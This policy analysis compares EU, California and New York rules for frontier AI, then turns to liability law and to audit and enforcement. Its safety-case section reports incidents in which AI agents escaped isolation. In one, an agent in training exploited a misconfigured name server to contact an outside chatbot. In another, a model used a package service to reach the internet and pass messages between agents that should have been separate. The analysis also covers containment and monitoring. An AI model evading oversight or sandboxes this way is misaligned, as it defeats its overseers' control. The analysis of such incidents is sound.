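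### What the EU requires of model providers

Article 53 of the AI Act covers all general-purpose models. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The loan company needs this information to write its own instructions for the bank. Providers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

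Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect their models against theft and tampering.

None of these articles requires a person to supervise the model's individual outputs. When someone builds the model into a high-risk system such as the loan agent, that system's provider and deployer take on that duty. The duties in Articles 53 to 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

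#### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers can sign at any time, and those that do not sign must show compliance in other ways. The Code has three chapters:

- **Transparency** gives providers of all general-purpose models a standard form for their documentation. The form marks which details go to authorities and which go to companies building on the model.
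- **Copyright** commits them to respect website owners' machine-readable refusals when collecting training data, to reduce the risk of outputs that infringe copyright, and to accept complaints from rights holders.
- **Safety and Security** applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

Most of the large US developers have signed the code. The online encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, along with the European companies Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety chapter. As of January 2026, Meta had declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed. The European Commission keeps the current list.

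The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) first requires providers to write a framework for managing systemic risk. For each model, the provider must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The provider tests the model, compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. The provider gives the AI Office the framework and a detailed report on each model, but publishes only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

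The chapter also assigns responsibility to people inside the company. Someone has to be responsible for each systemic risk, others have to support and monitor that work, an internal audit function or similar body has to check it, and a board committee or equivalent has to oversee all of it. An engineer who runs a single test should therefore not be the only person answerable for a release. The people in these roles also need enough staff, money and information to do their jobs.

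Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well, with two exceptions. The provider can skip this step if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In that case, it must treat the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is practical because few organisations can test for biological weapons risk, but companies that offer evaluators poor access or short deadlines will qualify for it more easily.

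### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" developers and have most of the duties.

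The law deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk that a model would lead banks to unfairly turn away 10,000 people would fall outside this definition.

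A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including:

- the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies and how it reviews them before release
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased models
- the risks of using its own models internally, including models that circumvent oversight

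When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require outside evaluators, so the company can comply by reporting that it used none.

#### Incidents

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

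California's definition of an incident is narrow. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the state requires a report under that heading only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. Under the EU Code, the same theft is a serious cybersecurity breach that the provider must report within five days, even if no one is hurt. The Code's other deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

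OpenAI's July incident would be a hard case under California's SB 53. Nobody died, so the most relevant category of reportable incident is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. That category requires a materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes tests designed to elicit the behaviour. The July test concerned cyberattacks, so lawyers could dispute whether it was designed to elicit an escape. The public has no right to see any report a company files, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish annual summaries of anonymised, combined information from January 2027.

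#### Redactions, whistleblowers and penalties

Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. They do not have to send that version to an authority, so an official would first need a reason to ask for it.

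Whistleblowers partly fill this gap. Employees responsible for managing critical safety risks may report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager, and developers may not punish or silence them for doing so. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month and pass reports to directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections cover a small group of staff, and other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

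Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so the law sets no fine for a smaller developer that illegally fails to report an incident.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) concludes that this version closely follows California's SB 53, with a few important differences.

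The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the law's first version and replaces it with an article focused on transparency and reporting. The amendment removed the most demanding safety rule, which barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In other ways the final act is stricter than California's. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) obliges a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, while California's law requires a description of how it "approaches" them. A general description of a company's philosophy would probably satisfy California's wording more easily than New York's. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

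New York also requires registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the assessed costs. It must renew the statement every two years and after certain changes. The requirement resembles a licence, except that no official has to find the model safe. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), a company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

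For more serious breaches, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. None of the act's ten sections deals specifically with whistleblowers, so employees depend on New York's general labour law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The office could use them to define "in detail".

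The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still showed that date on 10 November.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 2027 |
| Safety duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Write a framework and follow it | Write a detailed framework and follow it |
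| Public disclosure | Training content summary; summaries of frameworks and model reports where necessary | Framework; report with each new model | Similar to California, plus a public list of registered developers |
| Confidential disclosure | Full framework, model reports and incident reports to the AI Office | Incident reports; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement |
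| Human responsibility | Board-level oversight, risk owners, internal checks | Internal governance of the company's choice; protected whistleblowers | Internal governance of the company's choice |
| Maximum sanction | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

The disclosure rows look fairly similar, but the two laws impose different kinds of safety duties. In the EU, a provider that faithfully follows a weak framework can still break Article 55, because that article separately requires it to reduce systemic risks. In California, the same provider would probably comply if the framework covered all ten subjects. The legislature acknowledges this limit in SB 53's findings, writing that it intends to create more transparency and that collective safety will also depend on developers "taking due care".

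### Could federal law replace the state laws?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and several people in Washington have tried to get it overridden. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a lasting override would have to come from Congress or a court.

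In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, the bill would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", probably including much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

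A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws, but it went further on safety. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted AI companies to have a duty of care and the government to have the power to block unsafe models. The House draft would only replace the states' disclosure rules with different ones, while the Senate draft would add a limit that neither state has. Both drafts were still proposals, so for now companies have to prepare for the state laws.

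SB 53 also lets California designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least as strict as its own. A company that follows that federal rule then satisfies the state's requirement.

### What have companies published so far?

Companies began publishing frameworks before any law required them to, and early assessments found the frameworks inadequate. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, graded seven developers in its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers judged what the companies had disclosed, so a developer with good private plans could still score badly.

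The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, found in December 2025 that the average openness score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Companies were especially secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models. Part of the fall reflects new questions and newly included companies. But scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, which suggests that much of the secrecy was a choice.

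#### One framework for two laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an example of what companies now write to satisfy the law. It serves as both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It defines three tiers for each of three risk categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. At the top cyber tier, a model with suitable tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

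Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it for signs that it may have reached a new tier. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as if it has. It does not release a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level, and it records its reasons when it accepts a risk.

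These procedures are sensible, but the framework includes no figure for acceptable risk. OpenAI calls its decision about thresholds a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. It has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation, and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. It says it "may" consult outside experts, which is weaker than the Code's general rule on external evaluation. Readers could therefore agree on every test result but disagree about whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

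The framework also leaves some doubt about which internal models it covers. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might circumvent oversight. The July incident involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

#### Assessments from inside the company

In 2026 outsiders began to examine more than published documents. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published their own investigation of the July incident. In November OpenAI announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure site for the work, interviews with employees, a process for disputes and rules on conflicts of interest.

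Assessors with this kind of access can discover that a company is not following its framework, which nobody can learn from the framework alone. But OpenAI chose to invite these assessors, and neither state law requires it to continue. OpenAI does support making outside assessment more common. In a policy statement, it backed two California bills, SB 813 on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

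### How would a safety case work?

A safety case sets out the reasoning for why a model is safe enough, which a published test result alone does not provide. It starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not harm anyone outside the company", breaks the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Critics can then challenge a particular step. Regulators in industries such as nuclear power use safety cases to decide whether a plant may operate.

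OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should be required to have structured safety documentation to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that improves a model through trial and feedback. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard because new abilities appear unpredictably as models improve.

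OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out the measures that such a case would have to defend. The company divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next one. 日本時事新聞 describes what OpenAI mainly relies on at each stage:

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
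| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, company messages and code | The model's own behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | The model's own behaviour, automatic filters and later investigation |

At the research stage, OpenAI thinks it cannot yet rely on the model's good behaviour to prevent harm, so the safety case would rest on isolation. The argument might be that the model has no internet connection, that monitoring will detect any connection it finds anyway, and that staff can then stop the model before it does serious damage. OpenAI tests the isolation by having its strongest models try to break out, and it has built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

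An incident on 20 September 2026 tested all three steps. An agent in training exploited a badly configured name server, the service that turns web names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work two and a half hours after that. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. The first step failed and the second worked. As for the third, a 35-second switch adds little safety if people need hours to decide to use it, so a good safety case would include evidence of how quickly staff give the order.

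Such an argument is often weakest in its claim that the layers are independent. A second barrier adds little if it fails whenever the first one does, just as a second officer adds little by simply agreeing with the first about a face match. Something like this happened in July, when the model used one package-management service both to pass messages between agents that should have been separate and to reach the internet.

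Someone also has to judge the safety case. In the nuclear industry, a regulator does this and can refuse permission. At OpenAI, the company's leadership "can approve or reject" the recommendations of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees the decisions, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. A company could write an excellent safety case and still accept a risk that an outside judge would refuse.

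### Do disclosure rules let companies set their own safety bar?

Supporters of the disclosure laws point out that nobody knows exactly where to set a safety limit. A limit written in 2025 could easily have been wrong for the models of 2026. Published frameworks and incident reports give lawmakers the evidence to set better limits later. California's legislature also found that companies' voluntary reports were too inconsistent to protect the public. Common requirements make the reports easier to compare.

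Disclosure also puts pressure on companies. Customers, journalists and employees can see what a developer promised, and the Attorney General can sue if the developer breaks that promise or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The burden is low because companies can reuse documents they already publish and the heaviest duties apply only to those with over $500 million in revenue.

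Critics can object that if the law costs leading companies little because it mostly requires what they already do, it will also change little at those companies. It also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if a model passes three of five dangerous capability tests, and another promises "appropriate measures". If both models pass three tests and both companies keep training, the second can argue that it has complied. The first has broken its framework and risks a penalty, so its lawyers will probably recommend vaguer wording the next year.

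SB 53 also lets a large developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore loosen an inconvenient threshold, release a model and publish the change four weeks later. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Earlier California proposals were tougher and would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

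OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports parts of both arguments. In August it said it was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. In September it rated its model Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this rating requires stronger safeguards. So the company did apply its own threshold, somewhat to its own disadvantage. But it was also rewriting the rules just as a model approached the top level, and it alone decided whether the new safeguards were enough. It is also hard to credit the state laws with the pause, since it followed a serious incident that would have embarrassed the company anyway.

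Disclosure does not remove the competitive pressure to weaken safeguards, and could increase it. A developer that reads a rival's weaker framework learns that it may lose customers by being more cautious. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but the company had to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

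OpenAI now proposes that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A company that holds back would then know that its rivals faced the same rule. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not proposed an exact threshold or explained how a developer would pass the check.

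## Who answers for harm, and can the rules be enforced?

OpenAI's leadership decides whether the company's own safety evidence is good enough. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will be in a similar position, because the AI Act lets them check for themselves whether a system meets the legal requirements before it goes on the market (a "conformity assessment"). Much therefore depends on what happens once somebody suffers harm or an authority suspects that a company broke the rules.

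Under the Act, the provider answers for a system's design and the deployer for its use. A bank that puts its own name on the loan program or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties too. The Act places no duty on the individual loan officer, but the bank can still discipline the officer, and other laws can punish an overseer.

### The overseer as a "moral crumple zone"

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that human operators can be blamed for what an automated system did even when they had little control over it. Elish named the idea after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The paper's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

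The best-known case involving AI is the death of Elaine Herzberg. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was sitting behind the wheel to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds:

- **5.6 seconds before impact**, the car detected Herzberg. The software changed its mind several times about whether she was a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and so failed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
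- **1.2 seconds before impact**, the software recognised the emergency. It then held back for a second, because Uber had added a delay to stop false alarms from causing sudden braking.
- **0.2 seconds before impact**, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down.

Nobody can react in 0.2 seconds. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and a few months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one.

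The Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. In March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

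Vasquez does not fit Elish's description perfectly, because she had some control. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But she was the only person convicted, even though Uber had removed the other safeguards until only her attention was left, and then did little to monitor it.

The AI Act mostly leaves cars to separate vehicle law, but its division of duties covers the decisions that the criminal case left out. Under that division, a provider would answer for software that could not recognise a pedestrian, and a deployer would answer for putting one tired person in charge of it. Incomplete records can also make it easier to blame an individual, as when a bank's log names the loan officer who approved a refusal but doesn't show that the officer had ninety seconds to review the file. The bank should therefore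 keep records of its staffing levels, time targets and any complaints from officers alongside the log.

### Who compensates an injured person?

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it gives injured people no right to compensation. For that they need liability law, and the main new EU instrument is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market on or after that date.

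The directive treats software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. A company that sells another firm's software under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. If a component is defective, such as the language model inside an agent, the injured person can also claim from the component's maker.

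Suppose a phone app wrongly tells a woman that a melanoma is harmless, and the delay means she needs much harsher treatment. She has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. She cannot see the app's code or test results, so the directive helps her in several ways:

1. **Disclosure.** If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present the material in an understandable form.
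2. **Presumed defect.** The court presumes that the app was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the app obviously malfunctioned, or if she shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
3. **Presumed cause.** Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
4. **Technical difficulty.** If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

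The company can try to rebut each presumption. For example, it might show that her melanoma was too small for any app or doctor to recognise when she took the photograph.

The directive also limits how far a company can shift blame onto an overseer. Under Article 13, someone else's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, even if it contributed to the harm. If a hospital doctor should have noticed the app's error but did not, the patient can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may then pursue the hospital under national law, but the patient does not have to wait for the outcome.

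Records may not last long enough for such claims. An injured person has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is liable. The right generally expires after ten years. The AI Act requires technical documentation to be kept for ten years, which fits that period, but it requires logs to be kept for only at least six months. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that lawfully deleted the log after seven months could argue it has nothing to disclose. The patient would then have to rely on the rule about technical difficulty.

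#### Harm the directive does not cover

The directive gives the loan applicant much less help. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or a lost opportunity. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, and notes that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear an agent's losses.

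A self-employed applicant whom the program wrongly refuses therefore needs another legal basis. If the refusal involved unlawful use of personal data, the applicant can claim compensation under the GDPR. Discrimination law helps people refused because of their sex or ethnic origin, but being self-employed is not normally a protected characteristic. A clear, measurable flaw in the program could deny thousands of people a loan and leave many of them with no obvious claim.

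The directive would not help Hugging Face claim against OpenAI for the July 2026 break-in either. Only natural persons can claim under it, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service.

#### Does following the AI Act protect a company?

Complying with the AI Act gives a company only limited protection. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An app could therefore meet every legal requirement and still be less safe than patients are entitled to expect. Meeting a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the AI Act, so it does not settle a patient's claim.

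Article 11's defence based on legal requirements applies only where complying with them caused the defect. That could happen if a law required a specific design that turned out to be dangerous. The AI Act mostly requires "appropriate" accuracy and "effective" oversight, so a company could rarely argue that the Act forced it to build a dangerous product.

A breach of the AI Act's safety requirements can lead a court to presume that a product was defective, while compliance only removes that argument and gives the company useful evidence of good practice. The patient cannot use a breach of the Act in this way until 2 August 2028, when its high-risk duties for medical devices start, almost 20 months after the new liability rules. Until then, she would have to show a breach of other safety law, such as the rules on medical devices.

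A company can follow an official standard and still have to pay for harm. Companies may find this unfair, but the standards leave many decisions to the provider, including how many melanomas an app may miss. If compliance gave full protection, a company could choose a lenient limit and leave harmed patients without compensation.

#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault. It included rules on disclosing evidence and, under certain conditions, a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. It could have helped people bring claims against deployers as well as providers, including for harms such as discrimination. The Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025.

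*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn AI liability proposal. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable in the same way as other manufacturers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist member Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system.

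Kokalari overlooks that the AI Act provides no compensation. But reviving the old proposal would fill only part of that gap, because it made existing claims under national law easier to prove. A self-employed applicant with no such claim would have gained little from it. Lawmakers drafting a new law would have to decide whether financial harm from a badly tested system deserves compensation at all.

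### What can an inspector check?

Liability law usually comes into play after the harm. An authority can act earlier, but only if it can find out that a requirement is not being met, and some requirements leave much better evidence than others. For the loan program, an inspector could look for the following:

| Requirement | From documents | By testing the system | By testing people at work |
|---|---|---|---|
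| Risk management | Whether the provider set its limits before it tested | Whether testing reveals risks missing from the file | Whether staff report problems |
| Data | Sources, gaps and corrections | Whether results differ between groups | Little |
| Logs | The list of events the system should record | Whether a test application produces a complete log | Whether staff can find and read the log |
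| Instructions | Whether they include the required information | Whether the stated error rates are correct | Whether officers know the program's weak points |
| Human oversight | Appointments, training records, working hours | Whether the override and stop functions work | Whether officers catch wrong recommendations |
| Accuracy and security | The provider's test reports | Error rates on new data, resistance to attacks | Whether staff respond to an attack |

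An inspector can check the instructions in an afternoon and the accuracy with a good set of test cases. Human oversight is the hardest to check because its most important feature is in the last column.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's requirements into a list of practical checks, using standards, audit manuals and research. The checks are either "controls", which examine procedures and safeguards, or "tests", which measure performance. Five of the seven checks for robustness and safety are tests. All seven for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over or that the system keeps an audit trail. None of these controls measures whether the operator takes over at the right time. The paper does not present the list as complete, but an authority that used it as it stands could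 approve a bank whose officers never notice an error.

Bauer, whose firm sells compliance advice, argues that this problem is built into human oversight because the ability to oversee a system is "invisible in the output". Suppose two banks use the same program and it makes no mistakes this week. Their decisions will be identical even if one bank's officers are alert and the other's approve everything. The better the program, the longer it runs without mistakes and the more the officers' skills decline.

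Bauer thinks a provider of oversight can prove its quality only by promising to pay if it fails. Suppose a failure costs the client €100,000 and the client can prove only half of such failures. The promised payment must then be at least €200,000 to cover the client's losses on average:

minimum payment = loss ÷ probability of proving the failure

The provider must also be able to afford the payment, and a court must be willing to enforce it. Many courts refuse to enforce a contractual payment far above the actual loss because they regard it as a penalty. English courts have enforced more of these payments since a 2015 Supreme Court judgment, if the payment protects a legitimate interest. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised keeping people capable of oversight as such an interest. The model is calibrated from legal sources, not estimated from real contracts. A payment to the bank also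 does not help an applicant whom the bank wrongly refused.

Bauer is right about ordinary output, but an authority can change the output by planting errors. If it planted 50 wrong recommendations among a bank's files, officers who catch 60% of errors would find about 30, while officers who barely look and catch 10% would find about five. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. A small test can therefore identify a bank whose oversight is purely nominal, although showing that oversight improves decisions takes a much bigger sample.

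The test would have to run over several weeks without officers knowing which files are false, or it would measure only how carefully they work during an inspection. The bank would also need to stop the planted decisions from reaching real applicants. An authority could start by asking the provider and the bank for their own test results, and give priority to inspecting any bank that has none.

### What happened when New York City required audits?

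New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, provides rare evidence of how such rules work in practice. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates that they use the tools.

The audit compares selection rates. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law does not set a minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

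For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices from 13. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean the tools were mostly fair, or that employers with worse results avoided publishing them.

The other 373 employers may still have complied with the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that decides its recruiters have the final say can conclude that the law does not apply, and outsiders cannot check this. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which the public cannot tell from a missing audit whether the employer complied.

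In New York, an employer can avoid the duty of transparency by claiming human oversight. An employer whose recruiters accept every score therefore has a strong incentive to describe them as independent decision-makers. The EU AI Act leaves less room for this because, in the Commission's view, human involvement does not take a listed system out of the high-risk class.

The audits also measure only bias by race, ethnicity and sex. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview in German and still scored six out of nine for competence in English. A tool that makes this mistake equally often for every group could pass the audit. Consumer Reports also mentions a tutoring company that settled a federal case over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The city's law doesn't require an audit for age bias, but general discrimination law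 prohibited the conduct.

#### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective".

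The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about such tools in two years. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls. Timko and Schmidt also report incomplete records and inadequate reviews of the bias audits in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

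Complaints are a poor basis for enforcing rules like these, even when the helpline works. Rejected job and loan applicants rarely know that software was involved, and they cannot tell from one rejection whether the software treats groups differently. An authority has to choose companies to inspect without waiting for complaints, and its inspectors need the skills to recognise a bad audit. The department in New York missed most of the problems, even though the documents there were much simpler than the AI Act's technical files.

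### Where does EU enforcement stand in December 2026?

No authority can yet fine the loan program's provider for poor oversight under the AI Act, because the high-risk duties start in December 2027. Enforcement has begun for general-purpose models, prohibited practices and some transparency rules. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out who has been responsible since 2 August 2026:

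- **The AI Office**, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises AI systems from the company that made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.
- **National authorities** supervise other AI systems.
- **The European Data Protection Supervisor** supervises AI systems used by EU institutions.

The Commission warns that enforcement also depends on member states properly designating and funding their authorities. It has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and another for companies that build on a general-purpose model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. These companies may be especially useful because they notice when a model's documentation does not match its behaviour.

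Before August, the AI Office could deal with model providers only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can now compel them to provide information. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines.

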